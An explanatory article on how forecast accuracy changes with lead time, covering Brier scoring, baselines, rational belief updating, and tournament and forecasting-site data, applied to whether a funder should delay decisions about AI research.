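# Do forecasts of AI and long-run outcomes improve as time passes, and how much is gained by waiting for evidence?

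## What it means for a forecast to improve with time

In forecasting research, a forecast is a probability that someone assigns to an event before the outcome is public. Researchers can compare these probabilities with what happened and measure how accuracy depends on lead time, the time between a forecast and the date its outcome becomes known. Accuracy usually improves as lead time shrinks. The size of the improvement matters to anyone who can delay a decision, since a better-informed judgement is one of the few benefits of waiting.

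A funder in 2026 might receive a proposal for research into supervising AI systems far more capable than present ones. The research would be very valuable if such systems exist by 2036 and work similarly to today's, but nearly worthless if AI progress stalls or takes a different technical turn. The funder can decide now, or keep the money and decide in 2028. The statement "forecasts get better with time" is not necessarily a reason to wait, because it covers three different claims, any of which can be true while the others are false.

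One claim is that a single event becomes easier to forecast as it approaches. The chance that these systems will exist by 2036 should be easier to judge in 2028 than in 2026, because forecasters will have seen two more years of AI development. A second claim is that questions about the near future are easier than questions about the far future. This compares separate events and is less informative for the funder than it seems, because the questions people ask about 2028 differ from the ones they ask about 2036 in more than their dates. A third claim is that forecasters themselves improve over the years, through practice, better methods or better software. Testing this requires holding lead time fixed, for example by comparing two-year forecasts made in 2016 with two-year forecasts made in 2026, on questions of about equal difficulty.

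A forecast can become much more accurate without changing what the funder ought to do, so none of these claims is enough to make a decision. Deciding whether a gain in accuracy justifies two years' delay requires a separate calculation.

### Scoring a probability

Most research on forecasting measures error with the Brier score, which a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau proposed for forecasts of rain. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way of grading forecasters that gave them no reason to shade what they believed. Write p for the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The error on one forecast is (p − y)², and the Brier score is the average over all forecasts. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that happens scores 0.01. If the event does not happen, she scores 0.81. Zero is perfect, 1 is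 the worst possible, and somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's own version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" together, so scores in some older papers are twice as large.)

Shading does not pay, and a line of algebra shows why. If the true chance of the event is q and the forecaster reports p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

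Only the first term on the right depends on what she reports, and it is smallest when p equals q. The second term is what she would lose even if she knew the true chance exactly. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, shows that the choice of questions can therefore change a score more than a real mistake does. Misjudging a chance by ten percentage points worsens a forecaster's expected score by only 0.01. Moving from events with a true chance of 10% to events with a true chance of 20% worsens it by 0.07, seven times as much, even if she knows both chances exactly.

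Over many forecasts the score splits into three parts. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Each group has a share w of all forecasts, a stated probability p, and a frequency q with which its events happened. Let b be the base rate, the frequency of the event over the whole set. Then

Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first sum measures failures of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. The second measures discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. It is subtracted from the score because better forecasters have more of it. The last term is the uncertainty set by the base rate. Many papers call the first term "reliability" and the second "resolution." The derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies the algebra above to each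 group, then rewrites the average of q(1 − q) as b(1 − b) minus the spread of the group frequencies around the base rate.

Suppose a forecaster faces 100 questions, of which 30 will turn out "yes". Two years ahead, she cannot tell them apart and gives every one 30%. Her calibration is perfect but her discrimination is zero, and her score is 0.21, all of it from the base rate. A year later, she has learned enough to put 40 of the questions at 60% and the other 60 at 10%. The answer turns out to be "yes" for 24 questions in the first group and 6 in the second. She is still perfectly calibrated, but discrimination now lowers her score by 0.06, to 0.15. If she had put the first group at 80% instead, poor calibration would have added 0.016 back.

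The accuracy gain from waiting is the expected fall in forecast error between now and a later date, such as the fall from 0.21 to 0.15. All of that fall came from discrimination. A forecaster can be well calibrated at any time horizon by repeating the base rate, so good calibration is weak evidence that she can predict the distant future. A low score is also weak evidence of good calibration, as Hoessly warns. On events that happen 1% of the time, a forecaster who always answers 5% overstates the risk fivefold and still scores about 0.012.

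The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide to scoring on that forecasting platform, a forecaster who goes from 99% to 99.9% raises her score by 0.009 if she is right and lowers it by 2.3 if she is wrong. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1.

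### Baselines

A Brier score of 0.08 would be very good on events that happen half the time, where always forecasting the base rate scores 0.25, but it is barely an improvement on events that happen 10% of the time, where the same strategy scores 0.09. Uncertainty differs between sets of questions whenever their base rates differ, which is why *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), a machine-learning paper that uses the same three-way split, compares the parts only within a dataset.

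A score therefore needs a baseline, a simple forecasting rule to compare it with. A guide to grading forecasts by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists two that weather forecasters use, the long-run average and "no change" from the latest observation. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's, so 0 means no improvement on the baseline and 1 means a perfect score. The forecaster with the 100 questions has a skill of 1 − 0.15/0.21, or about 0.29, after her year of learning. The same guide gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but nearly worthless.

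Brier's paper already compared forecasts with a constant baseline. In his example, rain fell on 3 of 10 occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, against 0.42 for answering 30% every time. He added that nobody would have known the 30% in advance. If the long-run average had been 20%, forecasting that every time would have scored 0.44. The two baselines differ little here, but one computed from the outcomes always benefits from hindsight.

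Baselines can also improve as the date approaches, which complicates the question of whether to wait. For example, a rule that predicts "no change" in the price of computing power is much more accurate a week ahead than ten years ahead. A forecaster's error can therefore fall steadily while her lead over that rule shrinks. A funder who waited for her better forecast would then have got most of the improvement from the rule, without her.

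Forecasts can also be scored relative to those of other forecasters. Metaculus' Peer score compares each forecast with everyone else's on the same question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares a forecaster's Brier score with that of the local crowd, meaning the median of the preceding 11 forecasts from different people. ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting systems, has used a third method, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes. It estimates how hard each question is and adjusts the score so that nobody gains an advantage from easy questions. These are sensible ways to rank forecasters, but comparison with a crowd from the same date is a bad way to measure the effect of time. If everyone on a question improves equally as the date approaches, nobody's standing changes. The average Peer score is always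 zero by construction, so measuring the improvement requires a fixed baseline.

Timing can distort the ranking of people too. Forecasting tournaments let participants revise their probabilities until a question is settled, and a participant's score is usually her average error from the day of her first forecast. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that she can improve her score by starting late, when more evidence is available. Filling the missing days with the group's average forecast helps only partly, because that average usually improves over time as well. So this year's participants may score better than last year's only because they started later.

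### One question over time, or many questions at once

There are two main ways to measure how accuracy depends on lead time. A within-question comparison uses earlier and later forecasts of the same question, while a between-question comparison uses forecasts of different questions with different lead times. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav distinguishes these from each other and from pooling all forecasts regardless of question. The methods can give opposite results, as in an invented case with two questions and four forecasts, where both events happen.

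| Question | Lead time | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will parliament pass the science budget next month? | 30 days | 40% | 0.36 |
| Will parliament pass the science budget next month? | 5 days | 60% | 0.16 |
| Will solar panels be cheaper in three years than today? | 1,000 days | 80% | 0.04 |
| Will solar panels be cheaper in three years than today? | 500 days | 90% | 0.01 |

The later forecast is better on both questions, with error falling by 0.20 on the budget and by 0.03 on the solar panels. But the budget forecasts, made with a month or less to go, have an average error of 0.26, while the solar forecasts, made with more than a year to go, average 0.025. An analyst who drew a line through all four forecasts on one chart would find error falling as lead time grows, and might wrongly tell the funder that waiting makes judgement worse.

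This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group can reverse when the groups are merged. Here the choice of questions produces it. People ask about next month's vote because the result looks close. Hardly anyone asks in 2026 how a particular vote will go in 2029, and the questions they do ask at that distance tend to be about things that change slowly or follow a trend. niplav found signs of the paradox in the records of a hobbyist forecasting site and suggests this explanation, contrasting population sizes, the climate and the movement of bodies in space with markets, elections and the weather. A longer horizon can also make the same question easier. For example, a swinging double pendulum is harder to predict one second ahead than an hour ahead, when it will have come to rest.

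Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, treat measuring long-range accuracy as a problem of question design. Experts will fail if asked to name the US president 25 years from now, but they will look skilled without having shown much if asked whether Pakistan is likelier than Iceland to acquire nuclear weapons. Any figure for the accuracy of long-range forecasts therefore depends partly on which questions were asked. It may also depend on who answered them, because participants often choose which questions to answer, and Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, observe that standard scoring rules ignore this choice.

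Wording can instead make distant questions look harder. Many questions ask whether something will happen by a given date, and a later date leaves more time for it to happen. If the chance is f in each year and the years are independent, the chance over T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. An event with a 2% annual chance therefore has about a 40% chance of happening within 25 years. The base-rate baseline rises from roughly 0.02 for the one-year question to 0.24 for the 25-year question, so even a forecaster who knew the annual chance exactly would score far worse on the longer one.

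Settled questions, meaning those whose outcomes are already public, are a biased sample when their deadlines are distant. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, a birthday that would have fallen in 2026. A researcher collecting settled questions in 2025 could include this one only because the answer was no. Similarly, a question about whether something will happen before 2036 can settle by 2026 only if it has happened. The base rate in such a sample therefore reflects how the questions were selected more than how often such events occur. Paleka, Goel and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which any answer could have been verified by the time of the test, which leaves fewer long-range questions to learn from.

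The within-question comparison suits a funder who has one particular question and can wait for more evidence. But if different people made the early and late forecasts, some of the fall in error may be due to the change in forecasters rather than to the evidence. The gain from waiting also depends on the kind of question. In the invented example, the error fell by 0.20 over 25 days for the budget vote, but by only 0.03 over 500 days for solar panels.

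## How arriving evidence reduces forecast error

Waiting improves a forecast only if the forecaster sees something in the meantime that changes her probability. For a calibrated forecaster who forgets nothing, the accuracy gain from waiting equals the variance of her later probability, as judged today.

### The gain equals the variance of the later probability

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% probability today and will read an informative study in a year. If she expected the study to raise her probability to 40% on average, she would already have reason to say 40%. So her possible probabilities next year, weighted by how likely each one is, must average 30%. Statisticians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale.

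A calibrated forecaster who gives an event a probability of p should expect a Brier score of p(1 − p), the error that remains even when her probability matches the true chance. This error is 0.21 when p is 30%, peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%.

Now write P for her probability next year. Seen from today, P is uncertain and has mean p. Her expected score next year is the average of P(1 − P), or p − E[P²]. The variance of P is E[P²] − p², so

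E[P(1 − P)] = p(1 − p) − Var(P).

Subtracting this from today's expected score leaves Var(P).

In the example, suppose the study has a one-third chance of moving her from 30% to 60% and a two-thirds chance of moving her to 15%, so the average is still 30%. Her expected score next year is one third of 0.24 plus two thirds of 0.1275, or 0.165. Her expected score now is 0.21, so the gain is 0.045. This equals the variance of next year's forecast (one third of 0.30² plus two thirds of 0.15²).

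This gain is an average, so a particular result can raise her expected error. If the study moves her forecast to 60%, her expected error rises from 0.21 to 0.24, and she ends the year less certain than she began. She was still right to read the study, because given its results, 60% is a better forecast than 30%.

For a calibrated forecaster, this variance is the discrimination term in the three-way split of the Brier score. According to the proof in *Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper on testing AI forecasting agents, the split is exact only if all the forecasts in a group have the same probability, so grouping 61% with 69% leaves a small remainder.

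### Three ways for evidence to arrive

Once a question settles, the forecaster's probability is 0 or 1 and her error is zero. Her total gain over the life of the question is therefore p(1 − p), regardless of how the evidence arrived. Augenblick and Rabin prove a more general result in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019 working paper, final version 2021), which holds for any stretch of time and any process that generates evidence. They define uncertainty as p(1 − p) and movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This is because, for a single step from p to P, movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − P), which averages zero because P averages p.

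In their example, a person watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will land heads. Her forecast starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0% and stays there, for a total movement of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then moves to 0% or 100%, for a total of 0.3125. The average is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

How evidence arrives determines how much of the gain comes early, but it can't change this total. The table tracks three invented questions, each with a ten-year deadline and a starting probability of 40%.

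| How evidence arrives | Gain after 2 years | After 5 years | After 8 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trickle: ten equal yearly shocks add up to decide the outcome | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Single revelation in year 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Quiet years: a 5% risk each year | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

A funder who waits from 2026 until 2028 to make a judgement about 2036 would gain at most 0.04 out of 0.24 on any of these questions.

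When evidence arrives in a steady trickle, most of the gain in accuracy comes late. After five years the forecaster has seen half of the shocks but has only a third of the gain, because the remaining shocks can still reverse the effect of the earlier ones. About 40% of the gain comes in the last two years. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found a similar pattern in financial markets. They used over 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to work out the probabilities traders gave to its future values. Uncertainty fell very little from day to day until a few weeks before the options expired.

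When evidence about something already fixed arrives gradually, the pattern is reversed, and the earliest evidence reduces error most. Augenblick and Rabin consider a forecaster who starts at 50% and gets independent hints about a hidden fact, each correct three times out of four. The first hint lowers her expected error by 0.0625, the second by 0.0375, and later ones by less still, because they mostly repeat what she already knows. Evidence on whether a drug works is closer to this case, while evidence on where a share index will stand in ten years is closer to the first row of the table. Waiting two years can therefore reduce forecast error a lot for the drug but hardly at all for the index.

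When the evidence arrives all at once, as with a court ruling or the result of a large trial, waiting reduces forecast error only if it lasts until that date. In the second row, a seven-year wait doesn't reduce the error at all, because the entire reduction comes in the eighth year.

Forecasts also change in years when nothing happens, which is the least intuitive of the three patterns. An event with a steady 5% yearly risk has a 40% chance of happening within ten years. After five years without it, the chance for the remaining five is 23%. The probability falls because less time is left, not because the forecaster has learned anything about the yearly risk, which is still 5%. Augenblick and Rabin describe the same process with a politician who wins an election only if he avoids a gaffe every day until the vote. His chance of winning rises slightly with each day he gets through and falls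 to zero if he makes one.

The creep doesn't break the martingale rule. At the start, there is a 23% chance that the event will happen within five years, raising the probability to 100%, and a 77% chance that it won't, lowering the probability to 23%. The weighted average is still 40%. A forecaster can therefore revise in one direction for years and still be rational, so the long one-way drift in forecast dates for general AI is a reason to suspect bad reasoning but doesn't prove it.

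In years when the event is unlikely, almost all of the expected accuracy gain comes from the small chance that it happens and settles the question. In the first year, that chance accounts for 95% of the expected gain. The gain counts fully in a Brier score, but it doesn't help somebody who wanted a warning before the event.

### When waiting teaches nothing

If the later probability is certain to equal today's, its variance is zero, so the gain from waiting is also zero. This can happen for two different reasons.

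Waiting does not reduce forecast error when everything observed before the event is equally likely under the rival views. Suppose two researchers disagree about a method for supervising AI systems. One thinks it will work at any level of capability, and the other thinks it will fail once systems become much more capable than their supervisors. Both expect it to succeed until then. Ten years of successes before that point would be equally likely under either view, so a funder who is undecided between them in 2026 should be just as undecided in 2036.

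Often the observations separate the views only slightly, because it takes a long time to learn how rare a rare event is. For example, two people might disagree about whether the yearly risk of some disaster is 5% or 1%, and a listener might think each is equally likely to be right. Five years without a disaster have a 77% chance under the first view and a 95% chance under the second, so after five such years the listener should still give the higher estimate a 45% chance of being right.

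The other reason is that some outcomes depend on chance events that happen late. The probability that a fair coin will land heads in 2036 is 50% now and will stay 50% until somebody tosses it. Many real questions are partly like this. For example, a close vote can depend on who falls ill that week. A forecaster can't look up the deciding facts in advance because they don't exist yet.

### Revisions that are not learning

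The formula applies to a forecaster who moves exactly as far as the evidence justifies. Real forecasters may not, but this can be checked without knowing what evidence they saw, because under rational updating movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. Augenblick and Rabin average both over a large set of revisions and divide the movement by the fall in uncertainty. A ratio of 1 is consistent with rational updating, while a ratio above 1 means that people change their forecasts without becoming correspondingly more certain.

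They applied the test to 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The ratio was 1.20, so the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify, and the size of the revisions overstates how much the forecasters learned. Excess movement also looks like a personal trait, because among frequent forecasters its level in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with its level in the second half. The volunteers were still far steadier than the public. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, ran the same test on a nationally representative survey of wage expectations and found a ratio of 5.18.

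Augenblick and Rabin measured the ratio of movement in probabilities to reduction in uncertainty, which should average 1. For prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, the ratio was 1.046 during sports matches, and 1.012 once they dropped very small trades. An algorithm that estimates each baseball team's chance of winning as the game goes on scored 0.931, so it moved slightly too little. The algorithm is also well calibrated, which shows that the variance formula requires a forecaster who forgets nothing in addition to being calibrated. Someone who responds only to the latest hint can be calibrated on every date, yet her probability will keep swinging back and forth.

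The test can't detect a mistaken revision that starts from exactly 50%, and a high ratio doesn't identify the cause. One possible cause is random error in the stated probabilities. If a forecaster reports 5 points too high one week, her next report will probably be lower, and the test counts both changes as movement. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) makes the same point about language models, noting that with enough noise in its answers, even a rational agent would appear to overreact. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that noise alone could explain their 20% figure only if reports near 50% had a standard deviation of 13 points, which they consider implausible. The cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to wait, because movement due to either noise or overreaction doesn't reflect learning.

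The errors also depend on lead time. In the options data, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found too much movement months before expiry, when news is a poor guide to the final price. In the last two weeks, they found no excess and sometimes too little movement. Sports betting broadly followed the same pattern. Their laboratory experiment suggests why. Participants reacted to a very weak signal as if it were twice as strong as it was, and reacted too little to a strong one. Overreaction gave way to underreaction at signals that were right about 64% of the time. None of this evidence covers lead times of several years, but if the pattern holds there, long-range forecasts will change often and readers will learn little from the changes.

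*When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) studies live prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. It reports that prices move in the right direction after public news but often not far enough, and that in thinly traded markets they keep drifting in the same direction afterwards. Some of the improvement in thinly traded markets therefore comes from traders catching up with old news, and a careful reader could have made the same correction on the day the news came out instead of waiting.

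*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compared the probability a language model gave at the start of its reasoning with the one it gave at the end. If a model updates rationally, the starting probability shouldn't predict the change. In forecasting questions and two other kinds of task, it usually did, and the higher a model started, the more its reasoning raised the answer. Larger departures from rational updating went with worse Brier scores. The result is a reminder that reasoning for longer isn't the same as getting more evidence, though the models tested, such as GPT-4o, are old by now.

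### Bias, information and noise

A forecaster's error can come from missing evidence or from misusing the evidence she has. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates the two with a model of how people turn evidence into probabilities. In the model, an event happens if the sum of all past and future signals bearing on it is positive. A forecaster sees some of these signals and forms her own impression of the total. Bias is the average gap between her impression and the true total. Information is how much her impression varies together with the true total (their covariance), and noise is the rest of the variation in her impression. Signals that don't exist yet count as missing information.

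They illustrate this with a forecaster who must give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. With no information, she answers 25%. If she learns the first toss, she answers 0% or 50%, and this variation comes entirely from information. If she wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she answers 36% before any toss, which is bias. If she learns the results of one toss and of an unrelated coin, but treats both as relevant, she answers 100% when both are heads and 0% otherwise. She has as much real information as someone who knows the first toss, but she is wrong a quarter of the time, for a Brier score of 0.25. Answering 25% with no information would have given her a better score of 0.19.

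Her answers also have a variance of 0.1875, which the formula for a calibrated forecaster would treat as perfect knowledge. In general,

expected Brier score = b(1 − b) + (average forecast − b)² + Var(P) − 2Cov(P, outcome),

where b is the base rate. For a calibrated forecaster the covariance with the outcome equals the variance, and the whole expression reduces to b(1 − b) − Var(P). Noise raises the variance and leaves the covariance alone, so it makes the score worse.

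Satopää and colleagues fitted their model to the Good Judgment Project, a set of forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They estimate that, for forecasts made thirty days before the outcome, removing all noise would have cut the comparison groups' Brier scores by about 50%. Removing all bias would have cut them by about 25%, as would supplying all missing information. These estimates depend on the model, whose noise term may absorb some systematic errors, and they cover only questions open for at most 180 days. When a forecast looks ten years ahead, far more of the relevant evidence has yet to appear, so missing information probably accounts for a larger share of the error.

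The tournaments tested several ways of improving forecasts without waiting. A short course in probabilistic reasoning improved individuals' scores from 0.21 to 0.19 (lower is better). Almost all of the improvement came from less noise, although the course's designers meant it to reduce bias. Working in teams reduced noise, added information, and was the only measure that clearly reduced bias. Superforecasters, whom the organisers had picked from the top 2% of the previous year, had the least noise and the most information. But even their information reached only 0.60 with a month to go, on a scale where 1 means knowing everything.

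Combining forecasts helps in a similar way. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied the same statistical model to language models trained with different scoring rules as their reward. The version trained on the Brier score improved mainly by gaining information, so the original model had apparently missed usable evidence.

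Waiting mainly adds information. It doesn't make a careless forecaster consistent, and an optimist can remain too hopeful until the outcome is obvious. Forecasters can reduce noise and bias without waiting, and the tournament results suggest that doing so helps most when the event is still some way off. Trained teams had a larger advantage over untrained ones 30 to 60 days ahead than in the final month.

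In the 30% example, suppose individual forecasters scatter around the calibrated answer with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. That noise adds 0.04 to each person's expected score, raising it from 0.21 to 0.25. Averaging 16 forecasters with independent errors cuts that addition to 0.0025, an immediate gain of 0.0375. Waiting a year for the study gains 0.045. A funder can do both, but if she compares one person's guess today with a crowd's average next year, she will attribute the whole improvement of about 0.08 to the delay, although she could have had nearly half of it without waiting.

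## How accuracy changes as an event approaches

The formulas so far describe how much a calibrated forecaster should expect to gain by waiting. Measuring how much real forecasters gained requires many people to give probabilities for the same questions repeatedly until the outcomes are known. Tournaments and forecasting websites have collected such forecasts, mostly made less than a year before the outcome.

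### The Good Judgment Project

Much of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams paid to forecast hundreds of political, economic and military events. The sponsor was the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence community's research arm. Teams could use any methods, and the most accurate team by Brier score won, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. The Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with the help of thousands of online volunteers. *Compromising improves forecasting* gives an example of an early question: whether Joseph Kabila would still be president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 31 January 2012.

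Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project were made one to six months ahead, according to Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review of long-range forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A superforecaster said in an interview that IARPA also wanted uncertain questions, with reasonable answers between 10% and 90% (Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). The project's results therefore apply to uncertain events less than a year away, and provide little evidence about slow trends or remote possibilities.

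*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) studied 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions over three years. Accuracy rose as the events approached and information came in, and confidence rose at about the same rate, so calibration stayed good throughout. The volunteers were overconfident by about 3 percentage points on average, or 1 point if they had taken a short training course and worked in teams. Since calibration hardly changed, nearly all of the improvement must have come from discrimination, meaning that the volunteers became better at telling which events would happen. This is what the theory predicts when evidence arrives.

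Ordinary forecasters and superforecasters improved at different rates as questions neared closing. Muehlhauser describes a chart from the project's unpublished fourth-year report to IARPA, which uses a measure of discrimination called AUC. AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. About 375 days before the questions closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than guessing. Superforecasters did much better than guessing at that point, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Both groups were almost perfect just before closing.

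This would mean that superforecasters learned almost nothing useful in eight months of waiting, then a great deal in the last four, if the same questions had been scored throughout. But few of the project's questions stayed open for more than a year, so the scores at 375 days come from a small and unusual set. If those questions were easier than the rest, the scores could look flat even though forecasts on each question improved. Muehlhauser thinks the chart is at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" at longer lead times. That is a fair reading, but one flat stretch is weak evidence for it.

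*Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, says in a passage Kokotajlo quotes that across all four years superforecasters were "more accurate" 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were 100 days ahead. A popular summary of the project says only that the two groups matched at those distances. Tetlock told a seminar the same year that superforecasters 400 days out did about as well as regular people about 80 days out (Tetlock 2015, in *Edge Master Class 2015*). The two claims needn't conflict, because he was describing curves of hits against false alarms, which measure discrimination, and the sentence in the book does not name its measure. In both comparisons, choosing better forecasters helped more than waiting six months would have. Kokotajlo warns that the ratio might not hold for other kinds of questions, because information about the weather goes stale in days while information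 about the climate stays useful for decades.

Later data show the same pattern. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021) compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 members of a public forecasting site on 108 questions posted on both groups' platforms. Forecasts were matched by question and day, so neither group could score better by forecasting later. Superforecasters' scores averaged 0.083 and the public's 0.130, after halving to match the scale used here. The public's forecasts just before settlement were about as accurate as superforecasters' forecasts from 30 days earlier. The public's forecasts 30 days before settlement were less accurate than superforecasters' forecasts at any point up to 300 days before settlement.

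Karvetski wrote this study for Good Judgment Inc, which sells superforecasters' forecasts. The comparison group was casual forecasters from the public, who answered fewer than three of the 108 questions on average, while the superforecasters answered 25. Combining the public's forecasts from the same day closed part of the gap, cutting their error from 0.130 to about 0.098. Combining the superforecasters' forecasts cut their error from 0.083 to 0.073.

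Charts like Karvetski's count days backwards from settlement, and that date is often unknown in advance. One of IARPA's questions was whether a foreign force would fire on, invade or enter Iran before 1 September 2012. If an attack had come on 10 March, a forecast made on 9 February would appear on the chart with a lead time of 30 days, but the forecaster would have faced a deadline nearly seven months away. A decision-maker can't plan to wait until a month before settlement if she doesn't know when settlement will come. The charts are most useful to her when the date is fixed, as with an election.

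Another measure of progress is when a forecast becomes permanently better than guessing. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* applies this measure to a crowd's forecasts about disease. On one question that lasted 21 days, the crowd did better than an even split between the possible answers on 16 days, and from day 5 on it never did worse. But the crowd rated the correct answer most likely on only 10 of the 21 days. Someone could therefore have had a forecast slightly better than guessing within a week, but would have had to wait longer to learn the likeliest answer.

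### Metaculus and PredictionBook

Hobbyist forecasting websites have records that stretch further. The table gives average Brier scores on Metaculus, from figures compiled in early 2023. The community forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. According to niplav, the weighted forecast combines forecasts from the site's best forecasters.

| Time before settlement | Questions | Community forecast | Weighted forecast |
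|---|---|---|---|
| At settlement | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 |

The community's average error fell by 0.033 between a year and a month before questions were settled. Combining the public's forecasts improved accuracy by a similar amount in Karvetski's study, though the questions were different. The community's average covers all topics, and it did much worse on questions about AI.

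The set of questions changes from row to row. Only 334 of the 1,710 questions were open a year before they settled, and the other 1,376 appear only in the rows above. If the 334 were easier than average, the community's error on them a month before settlement may have been well below 0.112, in which case the true gain from waiting was larger than 0.033. There is some reason to think they were easier, because questions that stayed open longer settled "yes" slightly less often, which makes a low error easier to get. The same effect could explain why the community appears to do better at three years than at one.

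The five-year row has only eight questions, which is too few to use. A single 95% forecast of something that didn't happen would contribute 0.113 of the 0.278 average score, and the other seven questions would average 0.19. The jump from 0.133 to 0.278 could reflect a real limit on forecasting several years ahead, or just two or three bad misses.

The weighted forecast's accuracy barely changed, with a score of 0.111 a year ahead and 0.106 a month ahead. As with the superforecasters, better forecasters seem to gain less from the middle of the wait, perhaps because they had already used the available evidence well. A funder who can consult only an average crowd therefore has more reason to wait than one with access to the best forecasters.

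Much of the error remains until a question settles. The community still scored 0.092 when questions settled, or 63% of its score a year earlier. Some of this error is lag, since a median of past forecasts takes time to reflect news. A question can also settle because of a surprise, in which case the forecast is badly wrong until the day it happens.

Roughly 30% to 37% of Metaculus questions settled "yes", depending on the date and the sample, so a forecaster who always gave the base rate would have scored between 0.21 and 0.23. The community beat the middle of that range by 0.075 a year before settlement and by 0.108 a month before, so its advantage at one year was about 70% of its advantage at one month. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because questions that stayed open longer settled "yes" less often, which made the base rate harder to beat.

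The Metaculus community's revisions allow a rough check within each question. Over the second half of the time each question had been open, uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), fell by 0.019 on average, and movement, the sum of squared revisions, averaged 0.024. The ratio of about 1.25 is close to the 1.20 that Augenblick and Rabin found for the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, but the Metaculus excess over 1 was too noisy to distinguish from rational updating. The sample included thousands of questions that were still open, some with decades to run, so 0.019 is a low estimate of the fall for a question about to settle.

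PredictionBook, an older and less formal site, has more long-range forecasts. Its 47,548 forecasts on settled questions appear to be more accurate the further ahead they were made.

| Lead time | Forecasts | Average Brier score | Score if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

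The last column is the average of p(1 − p), the score forecasters would have received if events had happened exactly as often as they predicted. It falls by 0.020 from the top row to the bottom, while the actual score falls by 0.022. So people gave more extreme probabilities at long range, and their confidence was about as justified as at short range. The simplest explanation is that the long-range questions were easier. niplav considers it unlikely that the pattern arose because experienced forecasters made more of the long-range forecasts. This doesn't imply that a given question becomes harder as its date approaches.

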